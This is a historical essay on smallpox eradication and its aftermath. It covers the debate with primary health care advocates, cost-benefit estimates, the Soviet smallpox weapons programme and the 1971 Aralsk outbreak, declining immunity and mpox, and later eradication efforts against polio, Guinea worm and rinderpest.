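In a 1975 article, Newell described a village boy who died of a minor infection. The boy was small for his age and full of intestinal parasites, and his family drank infected water. Officially the village had health care, because a clinic was within 10 km. Newell doubted that even a free clinic 5 km away would have saved him. He wanted villagers to decide what to do first, whether that was digging a well, planting a school garden or stocking drugs in the village shop.

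Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, turned this outlook into a general argument. They argued that health depends on income, schooling, housing and food as well as medicine, so lasting improvement requires a fairer distribution of resources and people with some control over their own lives. Outside experts can design a campaign that reduces one disease without changing any of this. On this view, counting the deaths a campaign prevents leaves out much of what health policy is for.

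Supporters of primary health care also had practical objections. One was that campaigns took staff away from other work. India's search of April 1975 occupied 115,000 workers for about a week, which adds up to roughly 2,200 years of working time. Another objection was that donors chose the priorities. Rifkin and Walt cite an argument by Unger and Killingsworth that foreign agencies favoured disease programmes because such programmes produced results that could be recorded and left existing institutions alone.

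Critics also complained that campaigns left little behind when the money ran out. Donald Henderson had objected to USAID's measles plan for the same reason. In *On the Eradication of Smallpox* (Henderson, 2011), he recalled that measles vaccine cost US$1.75 a dose, when West African governments could not afford yellow fever vaccine at 10 cents. Smallpox vaccine cost one cent, and if eradication succeeded, nobody would need to keep buying it. This is a good answer to the critics for smallpox, but not for a campaign that stops short of eradication.

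### The campaign's answer

The smallpox veterans replied that, in their experience, relying on clinics had worked badly. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the doctors who ran health centres had trained to treat patients who came to them, and they rarely went out into the community. Few centres vaccinated anyone, and those that did often used badly stored vaccine. Health centres reported smallpox late or not at all and rarely contained an outbreak. Hospitals did worse, and many of their staff were unvaccinated. Performance improved significantly only where smallpox staff trained the workers and kept supervising them. It was far easier to supervise 10–25 vaccination teams than 100–250 health centres.

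This criticism has much in common with the Executive Board's 1973 study, since both sides thought that existing services failed to reach most people. To fix this, Newell wanted to give communities more control, while Henderson and his co-authors wanted specialised staff, measurable goals and regular checks. Henderson was more generous about national health services in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (1987), where he called their capacity to carry out the campaign "gratifying" and thought they could take on more complex work if they had enough competent leaders.

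The veterans also argued that clear goals attract money. Politicians like hospitals because voters can see them, and patients are grateful for treatment, while people rarely thank a government for preventing an illness. A campaign with a target and an end date can compete for attention. But the veterans admitted that in most countries they had struggled to keep governments and donors interested in smallpox for much more than five or six years.

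The smallpox campaign's teams also gave other vaccines in many countries and trained thousands of health workers in vaccination and field epidemiology. The campaign worked largely through existing health services, whereas the malaria programme required a separate service.

The smallpox campaign's most important legacy was probably the Expanded Programme on Immunization, which WHO's members approved in 1974. Henderson recalled that enthusiasm for mass smallpox vaccination in Africa made his staff wonder why they were not giving other vaccines too. Coverage with vaccines against measles, polio, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus seldom exceeded 10–15% in developing countries. WHO and its partners aimed to reach 80% of the world's children by 1990, and Henderson reports that they did. He had an interest in crediting the smallpox campaign, but Cueto, who had no such interest, also attributes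 immunisation's popularity among donors partly to the end of smallpox.

### What eradication cost and saved

*Lessons and Benefits* puts international spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1979 at US$98 million, about twice what WHO had forecast. Endemic countries spent an estimated US$200 million of their own. The total comes to about US$23 million a year.

The international figure is fairly well documented, but it undervalues donated vaccine. Pricing the Soviet doses at production cost could add as much as US$47 million. The national figure is much rougher, based on financial data for Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and less complete records from elsewhere.

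Against this they set losses of more than US$1,350 million a year, based on conditions in 1967.

| Yearly loss | How the authors estimated it | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination in developing countries | 20% of 2,500 million people, at US$0.10 each | 50 |
| Care of patients there | US$2.85 per patient in India, scaled up | Over 20 |
| Production lost through deaths there | India's estimated loss, scaled up to 1.5 million deaths | Over 1,000 |
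| Precautions in the United States | A detailed study of 1968 | 150 |
| Precautions in other industrialised countries | An assumed US$0.25 per person | About 200 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the published total because the authors rounded the developing countries' losses down to US$1,000 million.

Most of the total depends on one assumption about India. In an Indian study, Ramaiah assumed that the 84,902 cases reported there in 1967 were about 2% of the real number, some 4.2 million. At US$2.85 each, caring for those patients cost US$12 million. Ramaiah put lost production at US$700 million, or about US$825 per death, which implies roughly 850,000 deaths, a fifth of the estimated cases. If officials had recorded 5% of cases, the estimates of cases, deaths and costs would all fall by 60%, and India's lost production would be US$280 million. The estimates could also be too low.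 WHO estimated 10–15 million cases worldwide, and if India had 64% of them, the same as its share of reported cases, it had at least 6.4 million.

The US$825 is also a narrow measure of a life, because it counts only the income a person could expect to earn in a lifetime minus what they would consume. It leaves out what the life was worth to the person living it. The total also does not include the cost of caring for people whom smallpox had blinded.

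The American figure is the best documented. It includes US$92.8 million for 14.2 million vaccinations, US$41.7 million for time lost from work, and US$14.5 million for checks on international traffic. The authors had no comparable study for other industrialised countries, so they assumed a third of the American cost per person.

The economic case for eradication holds even without the weakest estimates, which are those for production lost through deaths and for spending by industrialised countries other than the United States. Excluding both still leaves savings of about US$220 million a year. At that rate, the whole campaign would have paid for itself about 16 months after precautions stopped.

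*Lessons and Benefits* repeats a popular claim that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. With a contribution of US$25 million and savings of US$150 million a year, recovering the contribution would take about two months. Later prices may explain the difference.

### Selective primary health care

Supporters of primary health care could accept all these figures and still ask whether other programmes would have saved more lives for the money. In 1979 two American researchers, Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren, tried to compare the alternatives. They presented their ideas that year to the heads of the World Bank and other agencies at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation, where Warren worked.

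In *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980), a reprint of their 1979 article, Walsh and Warren called the Alma-Ata goal "above reproach" but unaffordable. They proposed that, until countries could pay for it, they should concentrate on a few diseases that killed many people and were cheap to prevent or treat. The package was childhood vaccines, tetanus vaccine for pregnant women, encouragement to breastfeed, malaria drugs for feverish children, and oral rehydration, a mixture of salts, sugar and water for diarrhoea. Mobile teams could deliver it every four to six months. Walsh and Warren left out respiratory infections, a major killer of children, because these were difficult to prevent and treat.

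| Programme | Estimated cost per infant or child death prevented |
|---|---|
| Basic primary health care in villages | US$144–20,000; median US$700 |
| Mosquito control for malaria | US$600 (infants) |
| Community water and sanitation | US$3,600–4,300 |
| Food supplements in Narangwal, India | US$213 (infants); US$3,000 (older children) |
| Selective primary health care | US$200–250 |

Walsh and Warren's comparison favoured their own proposal. It set the actual, very uneven results of the village projects against estimates for a selective package that nobody had yet tried. They calculated the package's cost from a mobile health trip in Botswana that reached 753 patients at US$1.26 each, and assumed that the teams would reach half of the mothers and children. They counted only deaths prevented, which left out the hours a water supply saved women who had carried water.

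By the same crude measure, smallpox eradication was cheap. If it had prevented only one year's deaths at the 1967 level, about 1.5 million, it would have cost around US$200 per death prevented, and that figure falls with every further year. Smallpox deaths would probably have declined somewhat anyway, but not fast enough to make eradication expensive.

UNICEF took up the selective approach under James Grant, its director from 1980. *The evolution of selective primary health care* (Warren, 1988) describes UNICEF's "Children's Revolution" of 1982–1983 as the breakthrough. It promoted four measures known as GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. WHO and UNICEF, which had organised Alma-Ata together, were soon at odds.

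*Selective primary health care: the counter revolution* (Newell, 1988) called the selective camp "counter revolutionaries" who ignored primary health care's core ideas, such as power, ownership, equity and dignity. Newell compared their programmes to the "malaria eradication disaster", and in 1989 argued that they would fail for a similar reason, the lack of a daily presence in the villages. *A Fundamental Shift in the Approach to International Health* (Banerji, 1999) went much further, accusing rich countries of inventing selective care to protect their commercial and political interests.

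Newell's prediction fits some health problems better than others. One vaccination protected a person from smallpox for years, so a team could vaccinate people and leave. A child with diarrhoea, however, needs help that week and again whenever the illness returns. *Lessons and Benefits* similarly warns that programmes requiring frequent contact with each person would be too costly in most areas.

He also had reason to fear that an "interim" strategy would become permanent. Cueto writes that many Latin American health ministries set up an underfunded primary care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI measures. But comprehensive care was hard to fund for reasons other than competition from selective programmes. WHO had no large fund for it, debt and recession squeezed health budgets in the 1980s, and many doctors opposed it. Donors who paid for vaccines might not have paid for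 village health committees instead.

### What later campaigns did for health services

Henderson and Mahler agreed on more than their dispute might suggest. In 1988 Henderson and his co-authors judged the prospects for eradicating most other diseases "not good". They wrote that no other campaign was likely to have fewer problems than the smallpox campaign, which had come close to failing in several countries. They also rejected the argument that a failed attempt would at least leave better disease control. After the malaria campaign failed, some donors had refused to support any further eradication effort. Henderson endorsed polio eradication only in 2011, according to Rorotoko's *On the continued appeal of disease eradication* (2011).

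The record of later vaccination drives supports parts of both arguments. In Colombia, where teachers, priests and police officers joined a national crusade, the share of infants vaccinated against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990. Cueto also credits the Expanded Programme with lasting improvements elsewhere, including refrigeration equipment, sterilisation and disease surveillance. Infant deaths in Colombia fell over the same period, but so much else was changing that the fall cannot all be attributed to vaccination. *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* describes a more general trade-off, in which vertical programmes quickly reached high coverage for their chosen priorities but took decisions away from communities.

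*Alma Ata 30 years* (2011) reports that by the 2000s many health planners wanted to combine the two approaches. Disease targets remained, however. Of the 27 infectious conditions reviewed by Khawar and colleagues, only leprosy had fully met the global goal of elimination as a public health problem, which it did in 2000. Caplan and Mamo warned in 2024 that long eradication campaigns wear down the commitment of funders, health workers and governments. The polio campaign, which began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, has lasted more than three times as long as the Intensified Programme took to reach its last case.

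## The Soviet smallpox weapon and the loss of immunity

Eradication saved money because countries could stop vaccinating. But variola virus still existed in laboratories, and ten months after the last natural case, someone caught smallpox in a university building in England.

### Birmingham, 1978

On 11 August 1978 Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, developed a headache and muscle pains. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. When a rash appeared, a doctor thought she was reacting to an antibiotic. She had been ill for 13 days before anyone suspected smallpox, according to the *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980). Her samples then went to the same laboratory, which was also the region's diagnostic centre for the disease.

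Parker died on 11 September. Health workers traced, isolated and vaccinated her contacts. Only her mother, who had been vaccinated on the day of Parker's diagnosis, caught the disease, and her case was mild. Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966.

There had been earlier warnings. In 1966 an outbreak in the West Midlands affected 73 people, and the first was probably a photographer in the department where Parker later worked. In 1973 two people in London died after an infection that began in a laboratory at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

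The laboratory was the obvious source to suspect in 1978, but nobody established how the virus had reached Parker. Investigators could not interview her or Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory. Britain's safety regulator prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case.

### Two official collections

The World Health Assembly recommended in 1977, and again in 1978, that only laboratories working with WHO keep the virus, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. By the end of 1983 the only declared stocks were at CDC in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow, the two laboratories that had tested the campaign's samples. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to Vector, a Siberian institute that had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Assembly set a date in 1999 for destroying both collections, but they still exist.

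WHO had to take each government's word that it held nothing else, and even an honest government could be wrong. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in an unused part of a storage room, and some of the virus was still alive.

### The weapons programme

The Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon while it supplied the eradication campaign with vaccine. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the biological weapons programme from about 1928 and lists variola major among the agents the programme had weaponised before 1972. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) traces the smallpox work to a military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow. The institute's scientists studied better ways to immunise people against smallpox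 in the 1950s, then received orders in the 1960s to develop weapons from viruses, including variola.

At first this broke no treaty, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and ratified in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. Around the time of the signing, the Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of the programme. Part of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of about 40 facilities disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest ever undertaken.

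The convention had no effective way to check compliance. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of an offensive Soviet programme. Western governments apparently first learned of the smallpox work in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. In *Biohazard*, he claims that after joining the convention the Soviet Union stockpiled "dozens of tons of plague and smallpox" near Moscow and other Russian cities. But Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the most important decisions. They learned about the military's work partly from conversations with military scientists.

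The 2012 history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg has the same limitation. They interviewed former Biopreparat employees and used memoirs and articles by Russian journalists, because the official documents are still classified. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found an index entry for a 1967 decree on chemical and biological warfare but could not obtain the decree. The evidence is therefore better for Biopreparat than for the army, which did the early smallpox work.

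In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention for some 20 years, and ordered it closed. Russian officials later denied that it had ever been offensive. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 history by CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, reports that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that the programme had closed.

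### The Aralsk outbreak

In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a city on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to WHO, although international rules required it to. The world learned of it thirty years later, first from a retired Soviet official and then from a secret medical report that Kazakh scientists gave to American researchers.

The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just returned from a voyage on a research ship. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, and a doctor diagnosed hives. Nobody recognised smallpox until 21 September. The authorities then stopped nearly all transport to and from Aralsk, isolated hundreds of people and vaccinated almost 50,000 in about two weeks. The seven patients who had been vaccinated before the outbreak survived, and the other three, a young woman and two infants,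 died.

The Soviet report suggested that the scientist had caught smallpox in a port, or that it had arrived from Afghanistan through trade. Alan Zelicoff, a doctor at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposed that the source was Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Her ship had passed near the island. Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, had told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test there had infected her, and that the head of the KGB had ordered him to keep quiet.

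Zelicoff interviewed the scientist by telephone in 2002. She told him that women on the ship were not allowed ashore, which would rule out infection in a port. She also remembered falling ill around 11 August, after she got home, whereas the Soviet report gave the date as 6 August. Her date fits her brother's illness better, but it is consistent with infection either in a port or near the island. The ship called at ports on 29 and 31 July and probably passed the island on about 30 July. All three dates are 11–14 days before she remembered falling ill, well within the incubation period of smallpox.

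Tucker and Zilinskas published replies from other experts, who disagreed about the cause:

- **Jack Woodall**, an epidemiologist in Brazil, thought there was too little evidence to choose between a port and the island. Smallpox was spreading in Afghanistan and Iran at the time, and Soviet officials routinely concealed epidemics, so secrecy proved little. According to the Soviet report, a friend on the ship had fallen ill too, a day before the scientist, who did not remember this.
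- **Peter Jahrling**, a US Army virologist, found the evidence for a test compelling, though circumstantial.
- **Sergei Popov**, who had worked in Biopreparat for more than 16 years, wrote that the military had tested smallpox on the island in the early 1970s. Biopreparat did not yet exist in 1971, so he probably knew about that year only second-hand. Orent (2002), in an opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that he had heard rumours of the outbreak for years.
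- **Donald Henderson** accepted that a test was a possible source and regarded the outbreak as further evidence of the weapons programme.

Burgasov was in a position to know, but he was a poor witness. He had spread the false story that contaminated meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which came from a military laboratory. He also claimed that everyone infected in Aralsk had died. His admission carries some weight because, unlike the meat story, it embarrassed the government he had served. A test is a plausible explanation, and perhaps the most likely if the scientist remembered correctly that she never went ashore, but nobody has proved it. Even Zilinskas's later paper is unreliable on the details. It gives the date of the outbreak as 1972 and the number of deaths as five, while the Soviet report he helped publish gives 1971 and three.

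### Was the Aralsk virus unusual?

Zelicoff also suspected that the Soviet military had chosen an especially dangerous strain. Three of the ten patients had haemorrhagic smallpox, a rare form with severe bleeding that was almost always fatal. In a Madras series, only 240 of 10,857 patients (2.2%) had it. He also thought that the virus might partly resist the vaccine. One vaccinated patient had 25 contacts, whom Zelicoff presumed were vaccinated too, and three of them (12%) fell ill. In a comparable study in Pakistan, one of 48 contacts (2%) did. If the two viruses had been equally infectious, chance would produce a difference like this about one time in nine, so the comparison is weak evidence.

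Henderson rejected both suspicions. He argued that doctors attributed haemorrhagic smallpox mainly to the patient's susceptibility, and that none of the three patients with it had infected anyone else. He assumed that the vaccinated adults had each been vaccinated only once, in childhood, and he considered protection against infection minimal after 20 to 30 years. The first patient recovered quickly, and none of her shipmates is known to have caught smallpox from a test.

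He was wrong about the vaccinations of at least two adults. Zelicoff lists a 33-year-old man as vaccinated three times, and a 36-year-old woman as vaccinated two and a half years before the outbreak. Her immunity is unlikely to have faded so soon, but the vaccine may have been weak. Other records suggest that vaccination in Aralsk often failed. When health workers revaccinated first- and second-grade pupils, 31.6% reacted as if they had never been vaccinated. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover of the University of Louisville noted that many of the boy's classmates had no vaccination scar, although their medical records listed them as vaccinated. Poor vaccination is a simpler explanation than a resistant virus, especially since vaccination and isolation together stopped the outbreak.

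### How much is corroborated

| Claim | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union kept an offensive programme after 1972 | Yeltsin's admission; many former employees | Very firm |
| The programme included smallpox | Pasechnik, Alibek, Popov and Burgasov | Firm, though no official documents are public |
| The military tested smallpox on the island | Burgasov, Popov and two former officials in Kazakhstan | Probable; some witnesses had only second-hand knowledge |
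| A test caused the Aralsk outbreak | Burgasov; the ship's route; the first patient's memory | Plausible but unproven |
| The Soviet Union stockpiled tons of smallpox | Alibek | Rests largely on one witness |

The two officials in Kazakhstan were Z. A. Rakhmatulin, the test site's chief of staff in the 1980s, and G. L. Lepyoshkin, who headed a biotechnology centre. Alibek also described smallpox tests on the island, but Zelicoff says Alibek did so publicly only after Burgasov's interview, so his account may not be independent of Burgasov's.

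This evidence shows that the US and Soviet governments could cooperate against smallpox without either learning what the other kept in its military laboratories. Soviet vaccine still protected hundreds of millions of people, and nothing suggests that Soviet doctors working for WHO knew about the weapon. But Zelicoff thinks that the Aralsk samples probably went to the Research Institute for Viral Preparations, which was also a WHO reference laboratory. If so, scientists whom WHO relied on to confirm cases knew of an outbreak that their government was hiding.

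Certification was correct despite the concealment, because the last Aralsk patient fell ill in October 1971, eight years before the Global Commission signed its declaration. But the Commission had checked only for disease, so a country could be certified while its government kept a smallpox weapon in storage.

### Why success made the weapon more valuable

Smallpox was a less useful weapon against a vaccinated population. Once eradication allowed governments to stop vaccinating, every new generation grew up susceptible. A country that secretly kept the virus therefore gained an advantage because everyone else trusted that smallpox was gone. Meyer and colleagues add that more people now have weakened immune systems and that air travel could spread an outbreak faster.

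The United States ended routine childhood smallpox vaccination in 1972, so most Americans under 54 have never had the vaccine. Many other countries continued until about 1980. The share of people old enough to have been vaccinated is much larger in older populations. About half of Japan's people are old enough, but only a small minority are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where half the population is under about 17.

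About three in ten people alive in 2026 were born before 1980. If 80% of them were successfully vaccinated, the coverage that the Intensified Programme aimed for, they make up roughly 24% of the world's population. It is much less certain how many of them are still protected. The table applies the containment formula from the West African campaign to three assumptions, with an R0 of 5.

| Assumption | Share of the world protected | Transmission that containment must prevent |
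|---|---|---|
| Everyone vaccinated is still protected | 24% | Over 74% |
| Half of them are | 12% | Over 77% |
| 29% of everyone born before 1980 is, the share with blocking antibodies in a Chinese survey | 9% | Over 78% |

If nobody were immune, containment would have to prevent 80% of transmission (the last column). Most of the loss of immunity that matters for stopping an outbreak has therefore already happened, and the figure will change little as the remaining vaccinated people die. When 60% of people were immune, as in much of West Africa in 1968, containment had to prevent only half of transmission.

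These figures are based on all-or-nothing protection, so they probably understate how much the vaccine still protects older people. Vaccinated adults in Aralsk caught smallpox but survived. Parker, however, died only 12 years after her vaccination, so past vaccination did not guarantee survival.

### Stockpiles, vaccines and drugs

The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made governments take the risk of a smallpox attack seriously. The United States decided to stockpile enough vaccine for every American. Its advisory committee on immunisation still recommended responding to an outbreak mainly by vaccinating the contacts of patients, and vaccinating only a limited number of health workers in advance.

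Jahrling thought this might not be enough. An attack could infect hundreds of people at once, whereas the teams in Africa had usually followed a few chains of infection at a time. He wanted the government to reconsider vaccinating everyone in advance. But at the death rate recorded in 1968, giving the old vaccine to about 290 million Americans in 2002 would have killed around 180. The toll would probably have been higher, because most younger people had never been vaccinated and a first vaccination is riskier. Stockpiling avoided those deaths unless an attack came, but responding to an attack would then depend on finding cases and delivering vaccine quickly.

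The threat also led to better vaccines. In 2007 the United States licensed ACAM2000, which manufacturers grow in cell cultures instead of on animals' skin. It still contains live vaccinia that can multiply, so it carries risks similar to those of the older vaccines. The European Union approved the safer modified vaccinia Ankara in 2013, and the United States approved it in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox. Japan stockpiled another weakened strain, LC16m8, which it had first licensed in 1975.

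The United States approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. By early 2020 its manufacturer had supplied two million courses to the American stockpile. Nobody could test it on smallpox patients, so regulators relied on animal experiments, which are limited evidence that it works in people. In human trials reported in 2024, mpox sores healed no faster with tecovirimat than with a placebo. Smallpox is much deadlier than mpox, so those trials don't show whether the drug would save people with smallpox.

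Stockpiles are also designed for a familiar virus. Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*, whose authors include members of a US National Academies committee, warns that new biotechnology could let an attacker get around them. In 2018 researchers reported recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, so guarding the two official collections no longer covers every way the disease could return. The paper recommends wider disease surveillance and the ability to make vaccines and drugs quickly in many places. Countries still save the cost of vaccinating every child, but they have had to bring back some precautions that eradication was meant to end.

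### Mpox

The loss of immunity has also left people more vulnerable to monkeypox, now called mpox. In 1978 Shooter's team knew of only about thirty human cases. Countries have confirmed well over 100,000 since 2022. WHO declared an international emergency in 2022, when mpox spread around the world mainly through sexual contact between men, and another in 2024, when it surged in central Africa. The second ended in September 2025.

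The smallpox vaccine protects against mpox, so the end of vaccination removed a barrier to its spread. When a virus barely spreads, a small change in immunity can determine whether outbreaks grow or die out. Suppose each patient would infect 1.2 others if nobody were immune. With 60% of people immune, the number falls to 0.48 and outbreaks die out. With 10% immune, it is 1.08 and outbreaks can grow, even though the virus has not changed.

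But declining immunity cannot be the whole explanation. In the 1970s the virus spread poorly even among unvaccinated members of patients' households. A gradual decline over four decades also doesn't by itself explain why the global outbreak of 2022 was so sudden. That outbreak spread through sexual networks, which gave the virus far more opportunities for transmission than the households investigators had studied in Zaire.

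Because mpox also has an animal reservoir, a campaign like the one against smallpox could not eradicate it.

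## Later eradication campaigns as a test of the conditions

Experts disagree about whether an animal reservoir always rules out eradication. The question came up in the late 1980s, when public health officials began to look for the next disease to eradicate. The Carter Center, founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, convened an International Task Force for Disease Eradication six times between 1989 and 1992. William Foege, who had led the containment work in eastern Nigeria, was then the centre's executive director. The task force screened 94 infectious diseases and published its *Recommendations of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* in 1993.

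### Biological and political criteria

The Task Force judged each disease on scientific and political criteria. The scientific questions were whether the disease had weak points, such as easy diagnosis or the lack of an animal host, whether there was a practical way to stop it, and whether anyone had already eliminated it from an island or region. The political questions were how serious people thought the disease was, what eradication would cost, whether the work would help other health programmes, and why control would not be enough.

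The 1997 Dahlem workshop in Berlin, which also produced the standard definitions, made a similar division. Dowdle lists its three biological indicators: an effective way to interrupt transmission, practical tests for infections that can spread, and a pathogen that needs humans to complete its life cycle. He adds that a separate reservoir is "not an absolute barrier" if the campaign can attack the pathogen there. The political criteria included commitment from the highest levels of government and foreign funding from the start.

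*Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* (Winter and Moss, 2024) gives a stricter version of the Dahlem list, with six preconditions. They include no known or suspected animal reservoir and lifelong protection after infection or vaccination. Guinea worm disease meets neither, yet it is now closer to eradication than any other human disease.

Neither version requires patients to be visibly ill, because a laboratory test can also find infections. Neither includes containment or cooperation between rival powers. The criteria therefore overlap with only part of the usual explanation for smallpox eradication.

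The Task Force concluded that six diseases could probably be eradicated with existing tools: Guinea worm disease, polio, mumps, rubella, lymphatic filariasis and pork tapeworm. More than thirty years later, none has been eradicated. The Task Force classified measles as "not now eradicable" but reversed that judgment in 2002, according to *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* (Sadiq, Kajani and colleagues, 2024).

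### Polio: infections that nobody sees

Polio looked like a good candidate for eradication. People are its only reservoir, vaccines prevent it, and the Americas had their last case in 1991, nine years before the global target date.

The trouble is that most infected people never look ill. Breman, de Quadros and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, put the number at about 150 infections without paralysis for each one with it. At that rate, the chance that the virus passes through 100 people and paralyses none of them is

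(150/151)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 51%.

The poliovirus would have to infect about 450 people before health workers had a 95% chance of seeing one paralysed patient. A polio team that finds a paralysed child has found only one of many infections, so vaccinating the child's neighbours, as smallpox teams did, is not enough. The campaign instead repeatedly vaccinates all young children across whole districts or countries.

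The polio campaign also looks for the virus itself, in stool samples and sewage. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage across much of the country, and Israel vaccinated close to a million children although nobody had been paralysed. Testing can therefore partly make up for a lack of visible cases, though few of the poorest countries could have matched Israel's response.

The oral vaccine caused a second problem. It contains weakened live poliovirus, which multiplies in the gut and can pass to other children. Where few children are immune, the virus may keep spreading for months and regain the ability to paralyse. An outbreak of 21 cases on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in 2000 alerted the campaign to this danger. Smallpox vaccine did not carry this risk, because vaccinia could not turn into variola.

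Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others. Wild type 2 was last seen in 1999, so in 2016 countries removed type 2 from the oral vaccine. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating, and growing numbers of children now had no immunity to it. In 2020 vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild virus paralysed 140. Caplan and Mamo think that a newer oral vaccine, which is less likely to revert, has made eradication more feasible.

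Wild poliovirus type 3 has also been eradicated. Type 1 remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together reported 99 cases in 2024, up from 12 the year before. Much of the difficulty there is political. In 2012, militant commanders in Pakistan's Waziristan region banned polio vaccination, citing American drone strikes and the fake vaccination drive the CIA had used in its search for Osama bin Laden. Gunmen have killed many vaccinators since.

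### Guinea worm: no vaccine, and a reservoir that appeared late

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. Patients often put the limb in water to relieve the burning, and the worm releases new larvae into it. There is no vaccine or medicine, and an infection leaves no immunity.

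The campaign interrupts this cycle at several points. Villagers strain their drinking water through cloth filters, and health workers treat ponds with a chemical that kills the water fleas. They also keep patients out of the water until the worm is gone. Governments pay cash rewards for reports of cases, and in 2025 national programmes investigated more than a million rumours, nearly all within a day.

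The campaign has cut cases of Guinea worm disease to almost none without a vaccine. In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people caught the disease. In 2025 there were 10 cases, four each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). A November 2026 WHO press release, carried by allAfrica (2026), gave the same total. Only one person was known to have caught the disease in the first four months of 2026.

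That patient, a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia's Gambella region, had probably drunk from forest ponds that baboons also used. Health workers admitted him before his worm emerged, so it never reached any water. According to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026), teams then visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people and checked 881 dogs and 282 cats. They found no other infections.

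The Task Force saw no remaining technical barriers when it assessed Guinea worm, and the target date for eradication was 1995. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues explain in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that infected dogs have complicated the campaign since 2012. The worms in people, dogs and cats belong to the same population, so an infected dog that walks into a pond can infect a village. From 2024 to 2025, human cases fell from 15 to 10, while known infections in animals rose from 664 to 684. The Carter Center (2026) reports that 445 of the 684 animal infections were in Cameroon, all in 19 villages of one district.

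WHO had declared Cameroon free of Guinea worm in 2007. It reclassified the country as endemic in April 2026.

Health workers can attack this reservoir, as Dowdle's criterion requires. They pay owners to report infected dogs, tie the dogs up until the worms are out, and teach people to bury fish waste, which dogs eat. They cannot tether baboons, however. Chad cut infections in dogs by 92% between 2020 and 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). Cameroon had 88 animal infections in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. But in November 2026 animal infections were rising again in Chad's Moyen-Chari province, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026).

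### Rinderpest: wild hosts that could not keep the virus

Rinderpest, a relative of measles, killed cattle, buffalo and many of their wild relatives. When it reached eastern and southern Africa in the 1890s, it killed most of the cattle in many areas and caused famine. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011. It is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated.

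Rinderpest shared smallpox's most important advantage, the lack of a wild reservoir, even though giraffes, wildebeest, eland and African buffalo could all catch it. In the early 1960s, after veterinarians vaccinated the cattle around the Serengeti in Tanzania, the disease also disappeared from the wildebeest there. The wild herds had been catching it from cattle and could not sustain it for long by themselves. Because nobody vaccinated these herds, infections among them also showed that the virus was still circulating. The last known outbreak, in 2001, was among wild buffalo in Kenya.

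The rinderpest campaign resembled the smallpox campaign in other ways. One dose of a vaccine that Walter Plowright and his colleagues developed in Kenya around 1960 protected cattle for life. An African mass vaccination campaign in the 1960s and 1970s almost ended the disease, but a few areas remained infected, and rinderpest spread across much of the continent again in the early 1980s. The later campaign used a vaccine that lasted about a month without refrigeration. It trained herders to vaccinate cattle in places that government vets could not reach, and concentrated on finding the last infected herds.

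In parts of eastern Africa, the last strains caused such mild illness in cattle that vets had to rely on blood tests to detect infection. These tests could not distinguish vaccinated animals from those that had recovered, so countries had to stop vaccinating and then check whether young cattle had antibodies. The campaign also had an advantage that no campaign against a human disease can have, since cattle cannot refuse vaccination and their owners lost money when animals died.

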